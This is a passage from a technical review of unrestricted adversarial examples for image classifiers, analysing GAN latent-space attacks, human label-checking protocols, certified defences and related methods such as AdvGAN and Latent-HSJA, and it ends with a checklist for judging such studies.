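On MNIST, therefore, the only safeguards during the search were the generator's training and the penalty for leaving z⁰. They help because the generator learned to make good images from codes drawn from N(0,1), and a code close to such a draw will usually give a good image too. But L0 works against them, because a mistake by the generator can lower it as much as a mistake by the classifier. Suppose the generator produces a nine from some codes when given the label four. If the target class is nine, the classifier correctly labels the image a nine, L0 is near zero,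 and the image counts as a success. Even if such codes are rare, minimizing L0 moves the search towards them.

Song and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect more mistakes from the classifier than from the generator. They consider a random matrix with m inputs and n outputs, whose entries are independent and no larger than K. If no input changes by more than ε, then with probability 1 − δ the average change in an output is at most

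4εK √(m(m log 2 + log(1/δ))/n) + εKm

A generator has fewer inputs than outputs, unlike a classifier. With δ = 0.01, the bound is about 144εK for a generator with 128 inputs and 784 outputs, and about 1,613εK for a classifier with 784 inputs and 10 outputs. Song and colleagues conclude that when f's prediction differs from the requested class, f is more likely to be wrong than the generator.

They call their assumptions strong, and the argument has other weaknesses. In a trained generator, neighbouring pixels change together, so the entries are not independent. The two figures are upper limits, so a network with the lower limit can still change more in practice. The average change per pixel is also a poor measure of whether the class changes, since a four can become a nine when a few pixels close the gap at the top.

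On SVHN and CelebA, λ2 = 100 gave the auxiliary classifier a strong influence. If its confidence in the source class falls from 0.99 to 0.90, the loss rises by about 9.5, more than twice the L0 of 3.91 in the worked example. This discourages images of the wrong class but not malformed ones, because the auxiliary classifier assigns every image a class. Wang, He and colleagues also object that an image it assigns to the source class may not look realistic to people.

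A NeurIPS 2018 reviewer of the paper by Song and colleagues thought that the sample digits looked distorted. The human check in the last step is meant to remove images that people can't recognise, but people only say which digit or sex an image shows, so a distorted digit can pass. A tester could also compare the discriminator's scores for the kept images with those for images from the unchanged starting codes. Much lower scores would suggest that the search had left the region where the generator works well. The tester could also add the score to the loss, but the search might then find images that the discriminator wrongly accepts.

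### Fooling images

Fooling images are images that people can't recognise but that a classifier confidently assigns to a class. They are outside O, so the oracle has no label for them and they are not unrestricted adversarial examples.

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used an evolutionary algorithm to make images that fool classifiers. The algorithm repeatedly altered an image at random and kept the result if it scored higher for any class than the best image so far for that class. When it could change each pixel separately, it took fewer than 50 generations to produce unrecognisable images that an MNIST classifier labelled as each digit with at least 99.99% confidence. The method worked less well on an ImageNet classifier. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was 21.59%, though images for 45 classes reached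 at least 99%.

They then evolved small networks that compute a pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce regular patterns. The median confidence on ImageNet rose to 88.11% after 5,000 generations. The images often had some feature of the class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball, but people who didn't already know the class would not have identified it.

Yet the same kind of pattern network produced recognisable pictures on a website where people chose which images to breed from, and the classifier's top label was often related to the name people gave the picture. The evolutionary search failed to produce such pictures because it selected only for the classifier's confidence. Similarly, a search through a generator's codes may not return a realistic image, even if the generator can make one. This risk is much lower for an AC-GAN than for a pattern network, because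 almost all the AC-GAN's typical codes give something like a digit, but it grows as the search moves away from those codes.

### The linear explanation

Song and colleagues explain why their search succeeds with an argument adapted from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). If each of the n inputs to a linear score can move by ε, the score can change by ε times n times the average size of a weight. Song and colleagues assume that the classifier's score is also roughly linear in the latent code, s(g(z, y)) ≈ w_g·z + b_g, and estimate the change at about ε·m.

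This formula leaves out the weights, so it is right only if their average size is 1. For the earlier classifier of sevens and ones, it would give a change of 78.4 instead of 1.57.

Weights also tend to be smaller in networks with more inputs. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, point out that networks usually start training with weights whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of inputs, d. A typical weight is then proportional to 1/√d, so the change in score grows as √d rather than d. They prove this for many standard networks at the start of training, and their experiments show the same growth after training, though strong regularisation weakens it. For a linear score on 128 coordinates with normally distributed weights of this size, ε = 0.1 changes the score by about 0.9, compared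 with 12.8 from the formula ε·m.

Whether 0.9 is large depends on how much the score normally varies. Tanay and Griffin (2016) argue in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that an image's ordinary score grows with the number of pixels as fast as the adversarial change does, so extra pixels don't affect how vulnerable the classifier is. They trained linear classifiers to separate threes from sevens at 28 by 28 pixels and at 200 by 200. To make the classifiers mislabel 99% of test digits, they needed perturbations of Euclidean length 4.6 and 31, respectively. This is about the same change per pixel, even though the larger images have 51 times as many pixels.

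Their objection is weaker for latent codes. Neighbouring pixels in a digit are similar, so their contributions to the score add up, but the coordinates of a code are independent with mean zero, so their contributions mostly cancel. The score w_g·z has a standard deviation of ‖w_g‖, the Euclidean length of the weight vector. A move within ε changes the score by at most ε√m standard deviations, which is 1.13 when m = 128 and ε = 0.1. Extra coordinates can therefore make an attack easier, but this effect grows at most in proportion to √m.

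The shift also has to reach the decision boundary. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes that a small perturbation can flip a linear classifier's decision if the score is small compared with the length of the weight vector. Suppose the score is linear and f mislabels 1% of the images that the generator makes for the source class. The boundary is then 2.33 standard deviations from the average score, and a shift of 1.13 is enough to reach it from at most 12% of starting codes. From the others, the search has to incur the penalty for going further or start again. Song and colleagues avoid this question by assuming that f is right for every starting code. Taken literally, this assumption would leave no errors to find, since every code the search can reach is also a possible starting code.

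Crossing the boundary does not always produce an adversarial example. Tanay and Griffin constructed images whose left half was random noise and whose right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier separated the classes perfectly, and following its gradient across the boundary turned the black half white, so the true class changed along with the prediction. Similarly, moving in latent space can change which digit the generator draws.

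The evidence on linearity is mixed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are less linear towards FGSM examples than in random directions, and argues that this refutes the linear explanation. But a function made of many short straight pieces can still stay close to one line, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that predictions from the gradient alone closely matched the measured damage. Both results concern changes to pixels. With a generator in front of the classifier, the code passes through two deep networks to produce the score, so the score may curve more. A tester can check this by plotting the score along the line from z⁰ to the final code and comparing it with the straight line predicted from the gradient at z⁰.

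*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) offers a different explanation that doesn't need linearity. It uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which gives the smallest possible share of random codes that lie within a given distance of a set. If no class takes up more than half of the codes, then for any classifier and any generator, at least 83% of codes are within a distance of 2 of a code that gets a different label. That distance is short, since a typical code of 128 coordinates is about 11 from the origin. However, the different label may be correct. The paper's generator takes no class as input, so changing the code can turn a three into an eight.

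*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) applies the same inequality to errors instead of labels, for images with Gaussian noise added. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) proves a similar link, for any model, between the error rate and the distance to the nearest error for points on a sphere. The inequality also applies to Song and colleagues' 2018 attack because its latent codes are Gaussian noise. If f's label differs from the requested class for 1% of codes, at least half of all codes are within 2.33 of one of those codes. The distance is 3.09 if the rate is one in a thousand and 4.75 if it is one in a million.

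Simon-Gabriel and colleagues object to explanations of this type because real images don't spread evenly through pixel space, but the objection doesn't apply to latent codes, which do follow the assumed distribution. The inequality shows only that disagreements are nearby. The gradient search still has to find them, and people still have to decide whether the classifier or the generator made the mistake.

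## Checking the true label and reading the success rate

Running the target classifier on a generated image gives the classifier's label, but people have to supply the true label. The success rates that Song and colleagues published mostly measure how people labeled the images.

### Why a generated image needs a label check

A perturbation attack starts from a test image with a known label and changes it by at most ε, which is assumed to be too little to change the true label. A generated image has no labelled original, only the class that the tester requested, and the generator may have produced a different class or nothing recognisable.

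The assumption can fail for perturbations too, if ε is large. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tried to change the digit people see in an MNIST image without exceeding ε. They made some changes by hand and others with an automated method guided by the closest image of another class, after small shifts and rotations. An attempt succeeded if more than 70% of labellers agreed on a new digit. When each pixel could change by up to 0.3, the automated method succeeded 21% of the time and the manual one 26%. At 0.4, the rates were 37% and 88%. The noise version of the 2018 attack also allows changes of 0.3 on MNIST. Noise chosen to fool a classifier is much less likely to redraw a digit than a change designed to do so, but at this size a tester shouldn't assume the label still holds.

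*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) distinguishes validity from label preservation. An image is valid if a person can confidently give it a label from the classifier's list, and it preserves its label if that label is the intended one. A scribble is invalid, while a clear nine generated in place of a four is valid but does not preserve its label. A study that checks only validity can therefore count a correct answer, such as "nine" for that image, as an error.

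### The labelling protocol

Song and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to label images. Each worker saw ten images, each with a button for every possible label and an "N/A" button for images that were not legitimate or belonged to no class. Five workers labelled each image, and the majority vote became its true label.

In a first test on ordinary MNIST images, 99.6% of majority votes matched the dataset's labels, so the procedure works on easy digits. The generated images were less clear-cut, and all five workers agreed on only about 40% to 55% of them, depending on the dataset. The rate of unanimous agreement on ordinary images would show how much of the disagreement came from careless clicking.

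The voting rule strongly affects the success rate. Suppose each worker independently has a 70% chance of choosing the intended label for some image. At least three of five workers will choose it 84% of the time, but both of two workers will choose it only 49% of the time. Success rates from studies with different rules are therefore not comparable, even if the images are equally good.

### Results against the certified defences

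For each of the two certified MNIST defences, Song and colleagues made 1,000 untargeted images of every digit, without added noise. The table gives the percentage that kept their intended label.

| Intended digit | Raghunathan and colleagues | Kolter and Wong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.8 | 94.2 |
| 1 | 48.3 | 57.3 |
| 2 | 86.7 | 92.2 |
| 3 | 93.7 | 94.0 |
| 4 | 94.7 | 93.7 |
| 5 | 85.7 | 89.6 |
| 6 | 93.4 | 95.7 |
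| 7 | 80.8 | 81.4 |
| 8 | 96.8 | 96.3 |
| 9 | 95.0 | 93.5 |
| All | 86.6 | 88.8 |

The digit 1 accounts for nearly two-fifths of the failures against each defence. Without it, the average success rates would be 90.8% and 92.3%. The paper doesn't explain why ones failed so often. A one is little more than a single stroke, so perhaps the search has to move further from the starting code to find an error, and the image stops looking like a one. Comparing how far the codes moved for each digit would test this.

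Every image in the table fooled its classifier, because the algorithm discards any that don't. The success rate is the share of these images that people assigned to the intended class, so it measures how many are legitimate, not how often the classifier fails. The paper's statement that 88.8% of the samples can fool the stronger defence is therefore easy to misread as the classifier's failure rate.

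Suppose the search fools a weak classifier from every starting code and a strong one from only one code in a hundred, and people confirm 88% of the images in both cases. The published success rate would be 88% for both classifiers. Per starting code, the attack would succeed 88% of the time against the weak classifier and 0.88% against the strong one. Calculating the rate per starting code requires the number of restarts, which the paper doesn't report.

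### What a certificate covers

Next to their success rates, Song and colleagues list bounds of 35.0% for the first defence and 5.8% for the second, at ε = 0.1. Each bound is an upper limit on the share of dataset images that a perturbation of that size could make the classifier mislabel. Kolter and Wong's defence has certificates for 94.2% of the MNIST test images, which leaves 5.8%. The bound counts possible failures among ordinary images, whereas the 88.8% counts legitimate images among failures, so neither their difference nor their ratio means anything. (The table's caption says that the bounds are for the training set, but the text says test set. Anyone quoting them should check the papers on the defences.)

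A certificate covers only the images within ε of one dataset image, and an image made from scratch can be further than ε from every certified image. None of the successful images can be within 0.1 of a correctly classified, certified image of the same class, because the classifier would then have labelled them correctly. The attack is therefore consistent with the certificates, and the paper says it doesn't break the defence.

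A certificate also doesn't guarantee that the label is right throughout the region it covers. Tramèr and colleagues tested another classifier, which had certificates for 87% of MNIST test images at ε = 0.4. They altered images within that distance to show a different digit. The classifier agreed with people on 60% of the images altered automatically and 12% of those altered by hand. It had kept the original label, as certified, but people now saw another digit. More robust models disagreed with people more often on such images.

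A better measure of distance would help, but finding a perfect one is provably as hard as the classification task itself. With a perfect measure, every image would be closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class, so a tester could classify new images perfectly by their nearest neighbour.

### Targeted attacks and transfer

For the targeted attacks on adversarially trained classifiers, Song and colleagues made 100 images for each pair of source and target classes, or 9,000 for a dataset of ten digits. The last two columns again give the share of images that kept their intended label, among those that fooled the classifier.

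| Dataset | Accuracy on ordinary images | PGD success | Label kept, no noise | Label kept, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SVHN | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| CelebA | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

According to the paper, the PGD rates are not directly comparable because those attacks were untargeted and limited to small perturbations. They also have a different denominator, since they give the share of ordinary images on which PGD fooled the classifier. The rates are still useful for judging the classifiers. PGD fooled the SVHN classifier on 59.9% of images, so adversarial training had given it little protection even against small perturbations.

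The 91.1% reported for CelebA doesn't fit the stated number of images. Two classes give two source–target pairs, or 200 images, and 91.1% of 200 is 182.2, which isn't a whole number. The actual number of images must have been different, and readers can't calculate a margin of error without it.

Adding noise raised the rate by 7.4 points on SVHN but lowered it by 4.4 points on CelebA. The rate measures legitimacy, so the increase on SVHN doesn't mean that the classifier failed more often. The noise may have helped fool the classifier, so that the latent code moved less and the digit kept its shape.

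The transfer test has a more informative denominator because it includes only images that fooled the adversarially trained MNIST network and whose intended label people had confirmed. Song and colleagues ran other classifiers on these images, and the table gives each classifier's accuracy.

| Classifier | MNIST test images | Confirmed images, no noise | Confirmed images, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
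| Same architecture, ordinary training | 99.5% | 95.1% | 78.3% |
| ResNet, ordinary training | 99.3% | 92.7% | 73.8% |
| ResNet, adversarial training | 99.4% | 93.7% | 84.9% |
| Raghunathan and colleagues | 95.8% | 77.1% | 78.1% |
| Kolter and Wong | 98.2% | 84.3% | 63.0% |

Without noise, the three uncertified classifiers still got more than 92% of the images right, so most of the errors were specific to the network under attack. The certified classifiers did worse. The largest drop, 35.2 points for Kolter and Wong's defence, came with noise of up to 0.3, three times the maximum its certificates cover.

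The table lacks a control, such as accuracy on confirmed images generated from random codes without a search for errors. Even those images may be harder to classify than MNIST digits. If Kolter and Wong's classifier scored 88% on them, the search would account for only about 4 points of its drop to 84.3%.

### Whether people can spot the images

A perturbation attack can also beat the certified defences if ε is large enough. Song and colleagues raised ε for a 100-step PGD attack until its success rate was close to that of their own attack. They needed ε = 0.31 for the first defence (86.0% success) and ε = 0.2 for the second (83.5%). They then paired each adversarial image with a random image from the dataset and asked people to pick the synthetic one, which guessing would get right 50% of the time.

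Against the first defence, people picked out 92.9% of the PGD images and 76.8% of the generated ones. Against the second, they picked out 87.6% and 78.2%. If people either recognise an image as synthetic or guess, a score of 76.8% means they recognised about 54% of the images, and 92.9% means about 86%. The generated images were therefore harder to spot, but people could still often tell them from real digits.

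Matching the success rates doesn't make the two attacks equally strong, because one rate measures how often PGD fools the classifier and the other measures how often people confirm a label. The test also doesn't show whether the search made the images look worse. For that, people would also have to judge images from the unchanged starting codes.

One NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Song and colleagues was not convinced by the comparison. The reviewer thought the PGD images looked like ordinary digits with a "fuzzed background", which is easy to notice on MNIST's plain black but leaves the digit itself intact. A dataset with richer backgrounds, such as CIFAR-10, might have hidden the perturbations better. The objection seems right, since the test measures whether people notice any sign of manipulation, while an unrestricted adversarial example by definition only has to be a realistic image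 with a clear label.

### The reviewers' other objections

Another reviewer called the results against certified defences and adversarial training "somewhat misleading", because those defences target a different threat model, and asked for an explicit statement that the comparison was unfair. The published paper says that the threat model differs and the PGD figures are only for reference. But its abstract still says that the attack can "bypass" these defences, so a reader could conclude that the guarantees failed.

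The same reviewer objected that the datasets were small and simple, and that the method might not work on ImageNet. Song and colleagues explain in the paper that they chose digits and the sex of faces because workers find these easier to label than the classes of CIFAR-10 or Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. This is a sound reason for the choice, but it means that the results come from tasks where the label check is easiest. (The reviewer also suggested training classifiers on the generated examples.)

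A third reviewer considered the work unoriginal and pointed to AdvGAN, which uses a GAN to make adversarial perturbations, and to a GAN that generates internet domain names to evade a detector. The paper argues that AdvGAN's changes are small enough to assume the original label still holds, whereas the paper's own images need human evaluation, and that domain names have fewer constraints to satisfy. Two of the three reviewers raised their scores after the authors responded.

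### Does the classifier err more often than the generator?

Song and colleagues attribute most disagreements to the classifier because of Proposition 1 in their paper's appendix, a bound for random matrices with m inputs, n outputs and no entry larger than K. The proof first bounds how far the change in the outputs can be from its expected value for one fixed change to the inputs. It then extends this to the 2^m corners of the box of allowed changes, where the largest effect must occur. This adds the term that shrinks as n grows, and the expected change contributes εKm.

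A simpler argument gives a better bound. If no input moves by more than ε, each input changes any given output by at most εK, so m inputs together change it by at most εKm. The average change over all outputs is then also at most εKm. This holds for every such matrix, without assuming independence. Proposition 1 adds a positive term to εKm, so its bound is always weaker. Only that unnecessary term depends on n, so the proposition gives no reason to think that having many outputs makes a generator stable.

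The number of outputs could matter if the entries averaged zero and their effects largely cancelled, but the proposition doesn't include that assumption. The limit is still lower for a generator with 128 inputs than for a classifier with 784, provided K is the same for both. But K may well be larger for the generator, because its 128 inputs have to control the whole image.

In the attack on the first certified defence, human labellers agreed with the requested class in 86.6% of the cases where the classifier did not, so the classifier was usually wrong. But for the digit 1, they rejected the requested class in 51.7% of cases. Whether the classifier or the generator is more often at fault depends on the class and, as other experiments show, on the generator, the dataset and the search.

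### Latent codes that give the wrong class or no class

Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, searched latent codes with a genetic algorithm. It kept a population of 25 codes, recombined those closest to fooling the classifier, added random changes, and doubled the size of these changes when it made no progress. It stopped at the first mislabelled image. Two people then judged each image, and it counted as valid only if both recognised a class. These are the results for class-conditional GANs with the larger of two initial step sizes:

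| Intended images | Fooled the classifier | Valid | Valid with intended label | Share of fooling images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96 | 67 | 42 | 44% |
| SVHN | 83 | 30 | 15 | 18% |
| CIFAR-10 | 69 | 22 | 5 | 7% |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 85 | 71 | 23 | 27% |
| ImageNet, pizza | 99 | 86 | 44 | 44% |

Reporting only the first column would give 69 errors on CIFAR-10, but two people could confirm only five. A diffusion model did much better on pizza, where 63 of 73 images passed both checks, but only 4 of its 95 house-number images did.

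The 44% success rate on MNIST is about half the 85.2% of the 2018 targeted attack. The stricter voting rule probably explains part of the gap, but the generators, classifiers and searches also differed. The genetic algorithm kept codes within the range seen in training but did not penalize them for moving away from the starting code. Taking smaller steps did not reliably preserve the label. On MNIST, smaller steps produced only eight fooling images, five of which kept their label. On CIFAR-10, four of 46 kept theirs.

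Riccio and Tonella found that images can be highly recognisable and still have the wrong label. They tested five tools on the digit 5, with 100 images per tool and dataset. Sinvad, which changes latent codes directly, made SVHN images that people judged valid 90% of the time, but only 9% of the valid ones still showed a five. On MNIST, 100% were valid and 58% kept the label. (Both validity rates leave out images on which the two assessors disagreed.)

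They also tested two automated validators, which reject images that a network trained on the original data can't reconstruct well. The validators' verdicts matched people's 78% of the time on average. The validators only test whether an image resembles the training data, so they can't detect that a five has become a one. On ImageNet, the validators accepted every image, including Sinvad images that people saw as a patchwork of unrelated parts. On MNIST, they rejected many digits that people could read, because another tool had changed the black background.

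A search aimed at a particular picture can take a generator even further from its subject. Pasquini, Mingione and Bernaschi (2019), in *Adversarial Out-domain Examples for Generative Models*, chose target images from other datasets and looked for codes that made a generator reproduce them. They minimised

d(x_target, G(z)) + ρ(z)

where d measures the difference between two images and ρ penalises codes whose coordinates have a different mean, variance or higher moments from ordinary codes. GANs trained on CIFAR-10 produced close copies of images from five unrelated datasets. In almost every test on this type of GAN, 100% of the codes also passed a statistical test for having come from the ordinary distribution.

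Passing such a test is weak evidence that the image is legitimate. A test based on these moments ignores the order of the coordinates, so shuffling a code could completely change the image without changing the test result. The out-domain codes therefore show that a check on the codes can't replace the label check. They don't show that the 2018 attack's images were illegitimate, because that attack keeps each coordinate near its own starting value and doesn't target a chosen picture.

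Newer GANs seem harder to push this far. In *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs*, Friedman and Weiss (2024) ran a similar search on StyleGAN-XL trained on photographs of herons. When the target was a sports car, the closest image reproduced the background but not the car. The generator also couldn't reproduce most of its own training images, and returned realistic but different birds. This limits what a failed attack can prove, because a classifier may mislabel many real photographs that the generator can't produce.

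Checking the true label matters less when that label is very broad, such as "outlier". In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022) trained a generator on SVHN and searched for images that detectors would accept as CIFAR-10. They assumed that every image the generator made was still an outlier, which is reasonable because even a malformed house number doesn't belong to any of CIFAR-10's animal or vehicle classes. For a detector trained with outlier exposure, the search lowered the AUROC from 0.997 to 0.620.

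### Models as label judges

People are slow and expensive, so a tester may want a multimodal language model, which takes images and text, to judge the labels. Recent work on test generation still uses people. In *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) combined several measures of image similarity with a loop in which people supply further labels, and the loop improved average accuracy by 7.5%. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) used people to verify StyleGAN images and left automated checks to future work.

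Studies of model judges report very different levels of agreement with people. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), a judge matched people on 99.0% of 300 answers about images, but it was given the correct answers and only had to compare. A tester checking a generated image doesn't have the correct answer and is trying to find it. *Modality Maturity Index* (2026), a benchmark of models that handle several media, found only 66.5% agreement on image items, or 0.28 after correction for chance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

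Correcting agreement for chance matters when most images pass. If people confirm the labels of 87% of a set of images, a judge that accepts everything agrees with them 87% of the time, but its chance-corrected agreement is about zero. The two kinds of error also need separate figures. Suppose 60% of the images really keep their label, and the judge accepts 95% of those and 30% of the rest. The measured success rate will be 69%. If the tester estimates both acceptance rates from a human-labelled sample, they can recover the true rate as (0.69 − 0.30)/(0.95 − 0.30) = 0.60.

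*MMPCBench* (2026), a test of whether models notice flawed questions, is a good example of how to validate a judge. It used three judges from different companies, measured how well they agreed with each other, and compared their combined verdict with a majority vote of people on 180 questions. It also reported how well the people agreed among themselves (0.76, corrected for chance). Readers need that figure to tell whether a judge's score of 0.71 is poor or near the best possible.

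Agreement between models is a poor substitute for this comparison. In *From Images to Tasks* (2026), two models labelling the skills that image tasks require had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.679. A third model settled their disputes, and its agreement with a person was only 0.579, although this was measured only on disputed tasks and favoured the hardest ones. Models may also make the same mistakes as the target classifier, and the search selects for images that cause mistakes.

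Other validation figures need a careful reading of the method. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026) reports that an auditor accepted 718 of 719 verdicts. The only auditor was an author who could see the judge's answer, and the paper notes that the audit doesn't establish that all the generated labels used as correct answers are right. *VisInject* (2026) compares its judge with a "human" labeller that was Claude Opus 4.7, another language model.

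### A checklist for judging a study

1. Find the denominator of the success rate. It may be all starting codes, all images that fooled the classifier, or only those on which the labellers agreed. Look for the number of restarts.
2. Check that a success requires the intended label, and not only a recognisable image.
3. Look at the rates for each class, with the number of images behind them.
4. Find out how many people labelled each image, how the study treated ties and "N/A" votes, and whether the labellers could see the requested class or the classifier's answer.
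5. Look for two controls in the same labelling task: ordinary dataset images, and images from codes that nobody has searched. The classifier's accuracy on the second set shows how much of the damage comes from the search.
6. If the study claims to defeat a certified defence, compare the certified distance with the distance from each generated image to the nearest certified image of its class.
7. If a model judged the labels, look for a random sample of the attack images that people labelled without seeing its verdicts. The study should report wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately, and the people's agreement with each other.
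8. Make sure that the judge played no part in the search. Otherwise the search may have found images that fool the judge as well as the classifier.

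## Choosing a different generator or search method

Song and colleagues start from a random latent code, follow the target classifier's gradient, and repeat the search for every image. Other attacks start from a photograph, use only the classifier's outputs, or train a generator to produce misclassified images directly. A diffusion model can also replace the GAN. These choices determine what access the attacker needs, how much computation each image takes, and how likely the image is to keep its intended label.

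### Searching near a photograph

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, look for an adversarial image that resembles a given photograph. They first need a latent code for the photograph, but a generator only turns codes into images. They therefore train a second network, the inverter I, to go the other way. For images it minimises

E_x ‖G(I(x)) − x‖ + E_z ‖z − I(G(z))‖

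The first part is small when the generator can rebuild a photograph x from the inverter's code, and the second is small when the inverter recovers the code that produced a generated image. The attack then searches for the code z closest to I(x) for which f(G(z)) differs from f(x).

The simpler of the two searches draws 5,000 random codes within a small distance of I(x) and runs the classifier f on the resulting images. If no prediction changes, it widens the distance by 0.01 and tries again. The other search starts with a wide range and narrows it, which is about four times faster. Both need only the classifier's predictions, so they also work on a random forest, a collection of decision trees that has no gradient.

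The searches need many queries to the classifier. Against LeNet, a small network that labels 98.71% of MNIST test digits correctly, the adversarial code was on average 1.61 away from the starting code. At the settings above, the simpler search would need 161 rounds to cover that distance, or about 800,000 queries for one image. A tester with a copy of the classifier can run that many, but an online service would probably notice them or charge too much.

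Zhao and colleagues use the distance to compare classifiers without labelled data. A random forest with 90.45% accuracy needed an average move of only 1.24, and LeNet needed a longer move than the random forest for 78% of the digits. Across 80 neural networks, the more accurate ones tended to need longer moves.

Their definition of an adversarial example requires only that the prediction change. If f mislabels the original photograph, the new prediction may be correct. The search may also change the picture's true class. In a test on photographs of churches and towers, some searches changed the prediction from "church" to "tower" by turning a tree into a tower, and a person might well agree with the new label. The rebuilt photograph G(I(x)) can also differ enough from x to change the prediction before the search begins, and the distance then depends more on the inverter than on f.

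In a pilot study, people answered questions about 20 digits, with 13 responses to each question. They judged 88% of the images made against the random forest to look handwritten, and 71% of those made against LeNet. They did not have to name the digits, so the study did not check labels. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they assume small moves preserve the class, and that larger ones sometimes don't.

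### Searching when the classifier returns only one label

Na, Ji and Kim (2022), in *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries*, attack face classifiers that return only their top label, with no probabilities. Their method, Latent-HSJA, needs two photographs. The source photograph shows the person whom the final image should resemble, and the target photograph shows the person whom the classifier should wrongly report. An encoder finds a code for each photograph in StyleGAN2, and the search solves

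minimise ‖w − w_source‖ subject to f(G(w)) = y_target

The search starts at the target's code, where the classifier's label is the target person, and moves towards the source's code for as long as that label holds. Na and colleagues choose the steps with an existing attack called HopSkipJump, which they run on codes instead of pixels. It finds the edge of the target class by repeatedly halving an interval, estimates the direction of the edge from the labels of random points nearby, takes a step, and repeats.

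The test used 100 randomly chosen images and a classifier of 307 celebrities that labelled 87.82% of validation photographs correctly. The table gives the average similarity between the adversarial and source faces, scored automatically, with higher scores meaning the faces are more alike.

| Queries | HopSkipJump on pixels | Latent-HSJA |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.538 | 0.665 |
| 1,000 | 0.569 | 0.719 |
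| 5,000 | 0.728 | 0.797 |
| 10,000 | 0.821 | 0.811 |
| 20,000 | 0.895 | 0.819 |

Searching latent codes works better with few queries, because each step changes large features of the face and leaves no visible noise. With more queries, the pixel search catches up. The comparison also favours Latent-HSJA because its scores are measured against the encoder's reconstruction of the source, so they exclude any detail the reconstruction lost from the photograph.

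The method guarantees its reported 100% success rate, because the search starts from a picture of the target person that the classifier already labels correctly. The rate is therefore 100% before the first step, when the image isn't adversarial. The attack succeeds only if people would recognise the source person in the final face. Na and colleagues report similarity scores but no human judgements, and they note that the image is sometimes unconvincing even when the two codes are close.

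With permission, they also attacked Clarifai, a commercial service that recognises more than 10,000 celebrities. The similarity averaged 0.694 over five random pairs of photographs. They give the price as $0.001 per query, so an attack with 20,000 queries costs about $20 per image.

### Training a generator of small perturbations

A separate search for each image is slow if a tester needs thousands. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, train a generator to do the attacker's work in one pass. Their AdvGAN takes a photograph x and outputs a perturbation G(x), and the adversarial image is x + G(x). Training minimises three terms:

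L_adv + α·L_GAN + β·E[max(0, ‖G(x)‖ − c)]

L_adv is low when the classifier under attack assigns the altered image to the target class. L_GAN is the usual GAN loss, with a discriminator trained to distinguish altered images from originals. The last term penalises perturbations longer than c. The attacker needs the classifier's gradients while training the generator but doesn't need access to the classifier afterwards.

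These are perturbation-based adversarial examples, with pixel changes of at most 0.3 on MNIST and 8 of the 256 brightness levels on CIFAR-10. The generator made 1,000 of them in under 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for FGSM and more than three hours for a method that optimises each perturbation separately. These times exclude the generator's training.

An attacker without access to a classifier's weights can train a local copy on the classifier's outputs and attack the copy. A copy trained only on ordinary images may respond to altered images differently from the original. Xiao and colleagues therefore alternate between training the generator against the copy and training the copy on the classifier's outputs for the generator's latest images. Compared with using a fixed copy, this raised the success rate from 30.7% to 93.4% on one MNIST classifier and from 10.3% to 78.5% on a CIFAR-10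 classifier. On a third classifier, which had the same architecture as the copy, the fixed copy already gave 87.3%, so the extra queries helped most when the attacker had guessed the wrong architecture.

The paper's headline figure of "92.76% accuracy" is the accuracy that a robust MNIST classifier kept under attack in a public contest. The classifier mislabelled only 7.24% of the images, including any it would have mislabelled without the attack. With access to the weights, AdvGAN lowered the accuracy to 88.93%, while PGD lowered it only to 93.66%.

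Xiao and colleagues tested realism on 100 ImageNet-type photographs, with changes of at most 0.01. Workers saw each original beside its altered copy for two seconds and chose the altered copy as more realistic 49.4% of the time. With 500 choices, the 95% margin of error is about 4 points, so this result is consistent with guessing. The researchers did not ask workers what the images showed, though changes this small are unlikely to alter the label.

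*AdvGAN++* (2019) gives the generator the classifier's internal features instead of the image, and reports higher success rates than the original AdvGAN. Merrigan and Smeaton (2021), in *Using a GAN to Generate Adversarial Examples to Facial Image Recognition*, adapted AdvGAN++ to hide people from face recognition and asked whether it needs a discriminator. Their discriminator gave every image, altered or not, a probability of about 0.5. Training without it kept the success rate against the recogniser used in training at 98% and cut each pass over the data from 20 minutes to 15.

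An output of 1/2 everywhere seems more likely to mean that the discriminator learned nothing than that the generator was perfect, although in theory a perfect generator would give the same result. The models with the highest success rates also left visible artefacts that a working discriminator should have detected. Removing the discriminator may also have made the attack less robust to blurring. After a simple blur, the success rate was 87% with the discriminator and 59% without it, although one training run of each is weak evidence. Xiao and colleagues also found that the GAN loss helped, as their success rate on MNIST fell from 98.3% to 91.1% without it.

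### Training a generator of whole adversarial images

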